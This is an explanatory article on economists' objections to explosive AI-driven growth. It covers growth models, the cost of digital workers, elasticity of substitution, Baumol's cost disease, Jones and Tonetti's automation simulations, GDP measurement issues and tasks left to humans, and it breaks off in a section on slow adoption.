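# Objections to explosive economic growth from AI

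## What explosive growth means and why growth models allow it

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP) grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. GWP is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. The idea has supporters because several standard growth models, which economists built to explain the past century, yield growth this fast once machines can do all the work that people do. Critics answer that some tasks will stay with humans, that firms and governments adopt new technology slowly, that research keeps getting harder, or that energy, land and minerals will run short.

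### The 30% threshold

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023), a review of the arguments by two researchers at Epoch AI, kept that number but required gross world product (GWP) in some year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This stricter definition excludes a quick recovery after a disaster causes the world economy to collapse.

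Compounding makes the gap between 3% and 30% annual growth larger than it looks. At 3%, an economy doubles in a little over 23 years and is a third larger after ten, while at 30% it doubles in 2.6 years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten. The world economy is growing at close to the lower rate. The International Monetary Fund put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

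In a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson illustrates the rate with familiar changes. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. The first commercial mobile phone came out in 1983 and cost about $10,000, and by 2021 there were 3.5 billion smartphone users. That change would have taken four years at the faster pace.

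No large economy has grown this fast. The nearest precedent that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China, where catching up with richer countries brought sustained growth of around 10% a year, and close to 15% in some years. It would also be extraordinary for the whole world to grow at that pace, but "double-digit growth" is a weaker claim than explosive growth and needs less evidence.

### Why labor is the exception

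Growth models calculate output from a few inputs, chiefly labor, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because a society can spend part of this year's output on next year's machines. Human labor today is not accumulable, because a richer country can train and equip its workers better, but its wealth does not produce more of them.

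In Davidson's account, until about 1880 more output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth rose from 0.03% to 0.3% a year over thousands of years, then from 0.3% to 3% in a few hundred. Then families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. This ended the feedback loop, and income per person in the leading economies settled into growth of about 2% a year. The figures for early centuries are very uncertain, and most research on the very long run supports a different account, in which the Industrial Revolution raised growth in a single step. If so, there is less reason to expect another rise.

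When the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less to output. In Davidson's example, giving a billion good new laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise world output, but by the eleventh billion there would be hardly anyone left to use them. An AI system that could do any work a person does with a laptop would remove this limit, because investment could then supply the worker along with the tool, making labor accumulable again.

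### Increasing returns

Suppose AI can do every job. Capital then includes the machines that do the work, and Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A·K^β

Here K is the stock of capital and A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital and the usual measure of technology and efficiency. The exponent β is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital. If we built a second copy of every factory, including its machine workers, output would double, which suggests that β is 1. The copies can use the same designs as the originals, so nothing has to be invented again.

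Technology improves through research, and research gets harder as it advances. Economists often write this as

(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

where I is investment in research and the left side is the growth rate of technology. A positive φ means that further advances take more effort than earlier ones did, and λ measures how much a larger effort speeds things up. The ratio λ/φ is the returns to research, r: the percentage rise in technology that eventually follows from 1% more research input. Erdil and Besiroglu use r = 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

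If output rises by 1% and society keeps investing the same shares of its income, it ends up with 1% more capital and 1% more research. The extra capital raises output by β percent, and the extra research in time raises it by r percent. When r + β is greater than 1, each gain in output leads to a larger one, and growth speeds up. When the sum is below 1, each gain is smaller than the one before, and growth fades unless something outside this feedback loop, such as a rising population, keeps it going. With r = 0.32, growth speeds up if β is above 0.68, which is well below the value of 1 that copying factories would give. The argument therefore already allows for ideas getting harder to find, at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

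*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the theoretical literature, gives a condition that rearranges into the same inequality. The outcome depends heavily on how much AI automates. If it took over research and left production to people, β would stay near capital's present share of income, about a third. The sum would be about 0.65 and the loop would fade. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that, at this value of r, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth with a constant population, though it could bring a temporary surge.

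The accelerating case is called hyperbolic growth. Output follows dY/dt ∝ Y^c with c above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the model output becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson replies to readers who find this absurd that every growth model holds only within some range, and that this one would fail at physical limits if not before, which seems right. A more practical limitation is that the inequality determines whether growth accelerates, but not when it passes 30%. If r + β were only just above 1, growth could accelerate so slowly that some other constraint took effect first.

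Newer models produce runaway growth in other ways. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy accumulates data as well as capital, and more of either lets machines take over more tasks. Data alone or capital alone gives finite growth, but together they make output unbounded in finite time, even where machines are a poor substitute for people at any given level of automation.

### What a digital worker may cost

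Erdil and Besiroglu also make a case for explosive growth that needs no technological progress at all. They hold A constant and assume that doubling workers and capital together exactly doubles output:

Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.3

L counts workers, human or digital. The economy saves a share s of its output and divides the savings between ordinary capital and digital workers, each of which costs c dollars to add. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to digital workers. Erdil and Besiroglu fit A to US figures for 2019 (output of about $20 trillion, a capital stock of about $70 trillion, some 180 million workers) and get a steady growth rate of roughly 1,262·s/c^0.7, ignoring depreciation. For that to reach 0.3, or 30% a year, the cost of a worker must satisfy

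c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20%, which is in line with the historical record of Western countries, a digital worker can cost at most about $15,000 if the workforce and the capital stock are to grow by 30% every year. A worker at that price earns back its cost quickly enough for savings to fund this growth.

To see whether AI could cost so little, Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 chip prices, they calculate that this much computing would cost about $15,000 per worker, right at the ceiling. They do not strongly endorse the result. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second would make a digital worker ten times as expensive, and the economy would have to save its entire income. The calculation also assumes that software uses computing power as efficiently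 as the brain does. It leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs on the order of $100,000. It holds chip prices constant, although a rush to buy chips would raise them and better hardware would lower them. Depreciation of 30% a year would double the required saving rate to 40%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

The $15,000 figure is based on the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip that cost about $30,000, plus another $30,000 for energy over three years. At the 40% utilization that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, one H100 does the work of about 1.6 brains, so a digital worker that lasts three years costs about $37,500. The $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year of that worker's time, but c in the formula is the cost of adding a worker to the stock. With $37,500 in the formula, the required saving rate is about 38% before any depreciation.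 Falling prices could bring the $37,500 down to $15,000 in a little over three years if hardware costs halve about every 2.5 years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

A separate question is whether people would save enough. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models when the income from machines and other accumulable inputs yields enough saving to pay for further automation. Trammell and Korinek note that automation could raise or lower saving. It could raise saving, for instance, by moving income from wage earners to owners of capital, who save more. Erdil and Besiroglu find that slow construction, modeled as a lag of a few years between saving and finished investment, reduces growth only slightly.

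Another objection concerns what the extra output would consist of. A doubled human population buys twice as much of the same things, but digital workers may buy nothing, so existing people would have to want all the additional goods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this objection has some force where AI does not speed up research, but reply that in most countries, raising the average standard of living to that of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

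The stock of computing power is still small compared with the world's workforce. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if their software were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the chips' total capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years.

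### Substitution, level effects and growth effects

The discussion so far assumed that AI could do everything. Much of the dispute is about an economy in which it can do most things, where the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For example, a firm might have two equally important tasks, designing parts and fitting them. If AI multiplies the design work by 100 while the amount of fitting stays the same, output rises about thirtyfold when σ is 2, rises tenfold when σ is 1, and does not quite double when σ is 0.5. In the last case, no further amount of design work will take output past double, because no task can fully replace another when σ is below 1.

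Economists also measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of US studies with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, and Trammell and Korinek agree that the current value is no higher than 1. In many of the models that Davidson surveys, growth becomes explosive only if AI raises this elasticity above 1.

Partial automation can still raise output a great deal, but growth economists distinguish between level effects and growth effects. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, such as when a new port makes a country 5% richer and leaves its growth at 3% a year. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate, such as when a better way of organizing research lifts growth from 3% to 4% for good. The extra percentage point is barely visible in the first year, but after 70 years output is about twice what it would have been.

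A large enough level effect can count as explosive while it lasts. If automation makes the world ten times richer over eight years, GWP grows by 33% a year, even if growth then falls back to 3%. If the same tenfold rise takes thirty years, growth is only 8% a year, which is not explosive. An objection that shows only delay is weaker than it may sound, because an eight-year surge that begins in 2060 is just as explosive as one that begins in 2030. To keep growth below the threshold, an obstacle has to block most of the gain permanently or spread it over enough years. Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula for partial automation to argue that the gain could be very large even if humans still do some tasks.

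### The objections on the table

Davidson lists many of the same objections as Erdil and Besiroglu. Both cover diminishing returns to research, essential tasks that AI never automates, a preference for human providers in some services, regulation, scarce materials and other inputs, physical limits, and the failure of earlier waves of automation to raise growth. Erdil and Besiroglu add slow automation, unsolved alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what their developers and users intend) and faulty productivity statistics. Davidson adds that 30% growth is far outside anything on record, that models that predict infinite output are not credible, that no sector shows signs of an approaching growth explosion, that experiments take time, that people need time to adjust, that societies may choose to grow slowly, and that an unforeseen bottleneck may appear.

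### Whether GDP statistics would miss it

Faulty statistics differ from the other items on that list because they would distort the measurement of growth without changing the economy itself. The worry is that AI could transform production while gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of GWP, hardly changes.

GDP counts what people pay for, so it can miss the value of free digital services, though the known omissions are small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that free digital content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, find larger gains by measuring welfare instead. They use choice experiments to estimate how much people would have to be paid to give up a product. Counting the gains from Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year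 to welfare growth, and counting improvements in smartphones adds about 0.63.

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a 2026 working paper from the same research program, estimates that the benefit of AI chatbots to US consumers, beyond what they pay, was $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. The average user would want $124.50 to go without the tools for a month, but the median is $11.40, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. In a later survey wave, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026 while the number of users kept rising. The $56 billion gain from July 2025 to March 2026 is about 0.2% of US GDP. For 30% growth to look like 3%, GDP statistics would have to miss 27 percentage points. That would take free goods on an unprecedented scale, although AI could conceivably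 produce them.

Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that when statistical agencies revise early GDP estimates, the revisions show no systematic bias. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a revision compares one official figure with another and would not reveal an error in method that both share. They also argue that agencies in a booming economy would have the money and the motive to improve their methods, which is plausible but untested.

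Quality is harder to account for than free content. Statisticians try to price a fixed set of characteristics, so the US price index for computers fell by three quarters from 2005 to 2018, although few buyers in 2018 wanted a machine of 2005 quality (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI*, 2026). *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US AI production was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and grew by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for better hardware and algorithms. A sector with 0.8% of GDP and that growth rate would add about 20 percentage points to national growth if statisticians weighted it by its initial share of spending. The official US formula also values output at the later year's prices, which shrinks the figure considerably, and GDP does not separately count AI services that firms use up in making other products. Even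 so, the treatment of quality could change measured growth far more than free content does. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that the 2025 revision of the international accounting standards recognizes AI as a distinct asset, but that quality change, cross-border inputs and changes in how firms work remain poorly covered.

Rapid growth in the output of some goods need not produce rapid GDP growth. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the quantities of all goods, with each good weighted by its current share of spending. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted continually updated weights partly because computer prices had collapsed, as *What do GDP growth curves really mean* recounts. Suppose one group of goods takes 10% of spending and doubles in quantity every year while everything else grows by 2%. GDP grows by 11.8%. If the fast-growing goods become so cheap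 that their share falls to 1%, GDP growth drops to 3%, though their output is still doubling. The lower figure is not a measurement error, because the cheap goods lose weight as people spend their money on whatever is still scarce. New products also add little to measured growth at first, because they have almost no weight while they are growing fastest. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on GDP growth* makes a similar argument that even full automation need not produce high measured growth, though it does not consider this a very strong reason to expect slow growth.

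## How tasks left to humans hold back total output

Spending shifts toward whatever is still scarce. If other production depends on a scarce task, that task also limits how much the economy can make, however cheap everything else becomes. Economists call such a task a weak link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. It broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and better engines would not have saved it.

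Most objections to explosive growth describe a weak link. Patients may want a human nurse, a law may require a human signature, someone may have to check the AI's work, or researchers may have to wait for an experiment to finish. How much these weak links reduce total output depends on the unautomated share f (the cost-weighted share of tasks that humans still perform) and on how easily other tasks can make up for the human ones.

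### Two formulas for the gain

Suppose AI makes every task outside that share free and unlimited. Growth economists often write total output as

Y = [Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its importance. When σ is below 1 the exponent on Yᵢ is negative, so a larger Yᵢ makes that task's term smaller, and an unlimited Yᵢ makes the term vanish. The task is then no longer an obstacle, but doing still more of it adds nothing. In a competitive economy, each task's share of the sum equals its share of total cost. Once the other terms have vanished, the sum is f times its old value, and output has risen by a factor of

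f^(−σ/(1−σ))

This assumes that the people on the remaining tasks carry on as before and that nobody joins them. But AI has just freed a lot of workers. If they all move to the remaining tasks, and do them as well as the people already there, each of those tasks gets 1/f times as much effort. Output rises by a further factor of 1/f, which makes the total gain

f^(−1/(1−σ))

In the earlier example of designing and fitting parts, f is one half. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free design doubles output. If the designers then retrain as fitters, the amount of fitting doubles and output rises to four times its original level.

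These formulas explain most of an apparent conflict between two papers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that output would rise by only 18% if AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity (the formula gives 19%). They take cognitive work to be half of what the economy pays for labor, or a third of GDP, and set σ at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu, with f at 25% and σ at one third, get an eightfold gain. The two values of σ are close, but Jones and Tonetti hold human effort on the remaining tasks fixed, while Erdil and Besiroglu let workers move to those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's 18% would become about 78% if workers could move, and Erdil and Besiroglu's eightfold gain would shrink to twofold if they couldn't. The remaining difference comes mainly from f, which is two thirds for Jones and Tonetti.

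The 78% figure treats labor and capital alike, which is not quite right for this example. Half of the remaining two thirds of GDP is human work, and the other half is income from capital. If the displaced workers move while the capital stock stays the same size, output rises by about 48%. If investment then raises the capital stock in line with output, output reaches 2.7 times its starting level, a gain of 170%. The gain in this thought experiment therefore ranges from 18% to 170%, depending on how long workers and investors have to adjust.

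Erdil and Besiroglu tabulate the gains when workers move. The table below shows the results of both formulas for a range of values. In each cell, the first number is the multiple of initial output if human effort stays fixed, and the second is the multiple if workers move.

| Share left to humans (f) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 / 2.4 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2 / 4 | 5 / 10 |
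| 25% | 1.4 / 5.7 | 1.8 / 7.2 | 4 / 16 | 25 / 102 |
| 10% | 1.8 / 18 | 2.7 / 27 | 10 / 100 | 215 / 2,150 |
| 5% | 2.1 / 42 | 3.6 / 72 | 20 / 400 | 1,100 / 22,000 |

The 22,000-fold rise in output in the table's bottom right corner is not credible, because energy or materials would become weak links long before output rose that far. The left half of the table is more useful. At σ = 0.3, if f falls to about 16% and workers move, automation can raise output as much as ten years of 30% growth would. If workers do not move, f has to fall to about 0.2%, which amounts to automating everything.

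The assumption of infinite productivity has little effect on the result. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in the automated third of GDP already brings nearly the whole gain, because the other tasks then limit output. Whether workers can move to those tasks matters much more. A displaced lawyer cannot start work as an electrician next month, so the fixed-effort formula is the better guide to the first year or two, but it is hard to defend over a decade or more. Jones and Tonetti present it as a warm-up exercise, and in their full model labor concentrates on the shrinking set of human tasks, with the same exponent of 1/(1−σ).

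The other example is software, which accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Infinite productivity in everything that software does now would raise output by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by 0.9% at σ = 0.3. The gain at σ = 0.3 would be 2.9% if the people and equipment moved to other work. These small gains are a good reason to doubt that unlimited code would make the world rich on its own. They don't address the more common claim that better software will take over tasks outside the software industry, because that would lower f.

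### Baumol's cost disease

The formulas describe a level effect. To study the growth that follows, economists use an observation William Baumol made in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories have become far more productive. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere to attract people to the profession, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Where demand for the slow-improving service holds up, it takes a growing share of spending, and the economy's average growth falls toward the service's rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

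Computers seem to fit this pattern. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti show that information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became so cheap that its total value shrank relative to everything else, as one would expect with σ below 1.

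The decline in computers' share is a poor guide to the exact value of σ, though. If σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, the fall in US computer prices from 2005 to 2018 alone would have cut their share by more than 60%, about twice the actual decline since the peak. Software and network equipment, whose prices fell more slowly, may account for part of the difference. The rest could be because σ is higher than 0.3, or because computers took over new tasks as they became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth relies on this last explanation.

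### What automation has contributed since 1950

In their model, either capital or labor can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms switch a task to machines at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve quickly and people do not. Jones and Tonetti express this as

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machine improvement − human improvement)

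The baseline covers how fast people get better at their tasks, plus all other sources of progress. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation has spread, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 essential tasks for each sector and judge, decade by decade, how far each had been automated. By this measurement, which they call "heroic," machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over 1.7% of the tasks people still did in an average year.

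As automation proceeds, workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises labor's effective productivity by 1/(1−σ), or 1.43, times the automation rate. This comes to 2.4% a year. Labor's effective productivity grew by 2.3%, so the estimated baseline is −0.1%. This means people have hardly improved at their tasks in seventy years, apart from gains from schooling, which the official figures count separately. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today would probably not be much better than a 1950 graduate at inverting matrices without a computer. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks where labor costs are high. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for humans, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

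They then freeze the set of automated tasks in 1950 but let machines keep improving at their historical pace. Capital's share of income falls almost to zero because the machines are confined to tasks that no longer limit output, and 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. In individual sectors, freezing automation in 1987 removes 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers. Freezing it in 1950 removes 28% in agriculture.

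The 87% estimate is sensitive to its inputs. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have declined without further automation. An error in ChatGPT's answers would matter more. If the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reported, baseline growth becomes 1.1% a year and the advantage of machines over people nearly disappears, shrinking to 0.1 points. The estimate has also changed considerably between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave that February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

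Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) gives some independent support for the automation rate. It rates how well robots can perform the physical tasks in US jobs, and estimates that over the past 50 years robots became able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year, close to ChatGPT's 1.7%. But the 2% figure measures what robots can do, and firms may adopt them much later or not at all.

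### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. Output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and output rises again. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines keep the lead of 3.6 points a year that they have had across private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points a year.

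At the first speed, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. At the second speed, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labor.

Jones and Tonetti consider three endings for each speed: machines eventually do every task, never do 3% of them, or take over an ever larger share without ever finishing. At the slower speed, the three endings look the same for about 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, while permanent human tasks pull growth down to the rate at which people improve, which they assume to be 0.5% a year.

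Even if people always keep some share of tasks, growth can be explosive for a time while their share falls to that level. For a case in which people always keep 5% of tasks, Jones and Tonetti put the gain in output at 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6-fold, again with human effort fixed. Another calculation can start from their figures for 2023, when people did 19% of tasks and earned 58% of income. If people's tasks fall to 5% of the total, all cost about the same, and workers move to the ones that remain, each remaining task gets 3.8 times as much labor and output ends up about 8.5 times as high. That is growth of 31% a year if the change takes eight years, just above the threshold for explosive growth, and 5.5% a year if it takes forty.

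The ending in which automation never quite finishes is sensitive in a different way. Jones and Tonetti describe its long-run behavior with a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. Below 1, it settles at Φ·n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. The economy-wide calibration gives Φ = 0.95 and eventual growth of 19% a year. A value of 0.97 would give 32%. They also offer a rough formula,

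Φ ≈ [0.5% + (automation rate)/(1−σ)] / 3%

With an automation rate of 1.7% and σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, this gives about 1.3. So the supposedly ordinary future is close to the threshold for explosive growth, and it stays ordinary for the rest of the century because the feedback builds slowly. In this version of the model, weak links delay the acceleration and spread it out. Only tasks that machines can never do block it permanently, and we cannot determine from the historical data whether such tasks exist.

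The estimates have changed with each revision. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19% above trend, and in March they put it at 13%. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the faster scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere," reaches 13% by 2040 instead of just under 10%, while the slower scenario is almost unchanged. Jones and Tonetti published a further version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on November 23. Jones sums up the conclusion as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!", and it is much the same in all versions.

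In the journal article based on the same work, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all weak links, and that AI is still likely to change the economy profoundly over several decades. (He became a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic on June 30, 2026, after finishing the article.) Moll and Imas (2026) take a similar view of the timing in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

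### How low is σ?

Nobody has measured σ across tasks directly, because no data set covers all the tasks in an economy. The closest available measure is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of estimates with a mean of 0.3, as well as studies by Oberfield and Raval (0.5 to 0.7) and Young (0.4 to 0.5).

Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper bounds on σ. When wages rise, firms use more of what machines already make and also hand more tasks over to machines. An estimate for capital and labor includes both responses, while σ covers only the first, so σ should be lower. The argument is sound within their model, but it doesn't show how much lower σ should be, and most of the estimates they cite are above the 0.3 they chose.

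The newest version of the model appears to use an even lower elasticity (σ) of 0.2. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely 2026), an essay on this version, reports that output rises by less than 1% if tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive. If they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68%. The output formula gives a fall of 68% when σ is 0.2 and 39% when it is 0.3. A blog post from July also gives the model's elasticity as 0.2.

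A fall of 68%, and the low σ behind it, is believable for electricity, because most other work would stop if power stations produced a tenth of what they do now. It is not believable for hairdressing, because people would put up with long hair and spend their money on something else. Tasks that feed into many other tasks probably have a very low elasticity, and services that people buy for their own sake a higher one. A single σ for the whole economy will therefore overstate some weak links and understate others. Growth forecasts need to account for which kind of task AI leaves to humans.

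### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. He was responding to the January version, but his points apply equally to March's. His first point is that the model assumes each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas in reality inventors should target the bottlenecks, because whoever automates the scarcest task earns the most. This seems right, but that incentive has existed for a long time. Care, teaching and building work have been expensive for decades without attracting the inventions that would have made them cheap, and the historical automation rate already includes whatever effort inventors made. For the objection to succeed, AI has to make these problems easier to solve as well as more profitable.

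Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input that grows with investment. That would ease the main drag on growth, the slow growth of human labor. How much it would help depends on which tasks the digital workers can do. If they can do all of them, f is zero and the economy accelerates as Erdil and Besiroglu describe. If they can do everything except care for patients, patient care is still a bottleneck and the formulas above still apply.

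Another of Coey's suggestions changes the model more. Jones and Tonetti treat capital and labor as substitutes within each task, so better tools never make people more productive at the tasks left to them. Coey points out that people often use AI for joint production, in which a worker and a machine do a task together. A nurse with better monitors, for example, can look after more patients. Human productivity on the remaining tasks would then rise faster than the assumed 0.5% a year, which would raise the growth rate that the economy falls back to when some tasks are never automated. That rate could reach perhaps several percent without growth becoming explosive. Reaching 30% this way would require nurses, teachers and electricians to each get through 30% more work every year, which is hard to imagine continuing for long.

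Coey's remaining points concern AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself, where the bottlenecks are different. He does not build an alternative model, and quotes the economists' saying "it takes a model to beat a model."

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, accepts the model but not its dates. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), he argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, so what matters is when machines can do general physical work. He expects robots as capable as a typical human worker by about 2030, and reads Jones and Tonetti's slower calibration as putting them in the 2040s or later. He believes this explains nearly all of the difference between their forecasts and his own forecast of at least 30% growth by 2040. He doesn't think the historical trend counts against him, because the data series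 end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. He still expects weak links after 2030, but mostly in things like energy.

The formulas imply that McCluskey's case requires a sharp break with the past. Once the automated tasks are abundant, output grows at roughly 1/(1−σ) times the automation rate. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the rate since 1950. Even in the computer industry, the rate has been only about 4%. The pace of AI progress makes 17% conceivable for cognitive work. For physical work, the case depends on McCluskey's expectation that this progress will carry over to robots, and current evidence is mixed. According to Anthropic, robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks, but mostly in limited settings, and at today's prices they are cheaper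 than people for very few of those tasks.

### Work that customers want people to do

Some tasks may stay with humans even after machines can do them well. Jones and Tonetti list jobs they expect people to keep for at least several decades, including sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, rewiring an old building and playing professional sports. Rewiring is on the list only because it is difficult for machines, and customers will be happy with a robot that does it safely. Sports can keep their audience even when machines play better. People still follow the human chess championship, though chess programs have beaten every human champion for decades. For care and teaching, it is hard to say how much of the demand for a person would survive a machine that did the job better.

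Estimates of how much work this protects vary widely. The Korea Times opinion piece *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI will do little for productivity in child and elderly care, construction, hospitality and personal services. It argues that large gains will come mainly in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the US and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. That puts f near 80%. Even if AI made those three sectors' output free and unlimited and their workers moved to the other sectors, total output would rise by only about 38% at σ = 0.3. But this argument treats whole sectors as protected, when some of the work within them may not be. A care home also needs accounts, laundry, cooking and night-time monitoring, and most residents do not mind whether a person does the laundry.

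Counting individual tasks gives a much smaller number. Anthropic estimates that robots or language models can already do about 80% of US job tasks, measured by working time, at least to some extent. The rest is highly interpersonal work or needs physical skills that robots lack. If people kept only that 20%, and working time were a fair guide to cost, output at σ = 0.3 would rise tenfold if workers moved into the remaining tasks, and twofold if they didn't. Both adjustments are uncertain. Robots may be able to do a task in a tidy warehouse without having taken it over elsewhere, and customers may want a person for some of the 80% too.

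*AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes published estimates of the human share for measuring how people spend their time now rather than the minimum that the work requires. The post uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if a fraction f of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can go at most 1/f times as fast. The formula with workers moving reduces to this rule when σ falls to zero. The limit is fivefold if f is 20% and twentyfold if f is 5%, so uncertainty about f matters at least as much as uncertainty about σ.

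Jones adds that the human share might grow, because people in a very rich society may choose to spend more on arts, music and sports, where audiences want a human performer. He mentions this as a source of meaningful work, but it also limits growth. If a fifth of today's workers provide services that have to come from a person, and everyone else joins them, there can be five times as many nurses, teachers and musicians. Beyond that, the supply of these services depends on the size of the population.

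McCluskey answers that growth does not require such work. If machines can build factories, power plants and more machines, a shortage of kindergarten teachers will not stop them. This is a strong reply for physical production, because making steel does not depend on human musicians. It is weaker as a prediction about GWP, because if people spend most of their income on services from other people, measured growth will be slow even while factory output grows rapidly. The reply works for GWP only if people still want to buy enough of what machines produce, or if the machines' owners keep using most of the output to build more machines.

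## Slow automation and slow adoption

The formulas for partial automation give the size of the gain once machines do a given share of tasks, but not how long it takes to reach that share. Automation could be slow because AI can't yet do a task, or because organizations don't use AI that can. For example, a hospital might want a robot that can lift and wash patients when nobody makes one, while its clerks retype forms that software could read. More AI research shortens the wait for the robot, but it does much less to speed up adoption of the software, which depends on managers, budgets, contracts and habits.

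Neither delay puts a ceiling on output, so what matters is whether they spread the gain over enough years to keep growth below 30%.

### How slow automation would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years. That is 12% a year, which is double-digit growth but below the 30% that counts as explosive. To average 30% a year, a 10,000-fold rise has to happen in about 35 years, a hundredfold rise in about 17 and a half, and a tenfold rise in just under nine.

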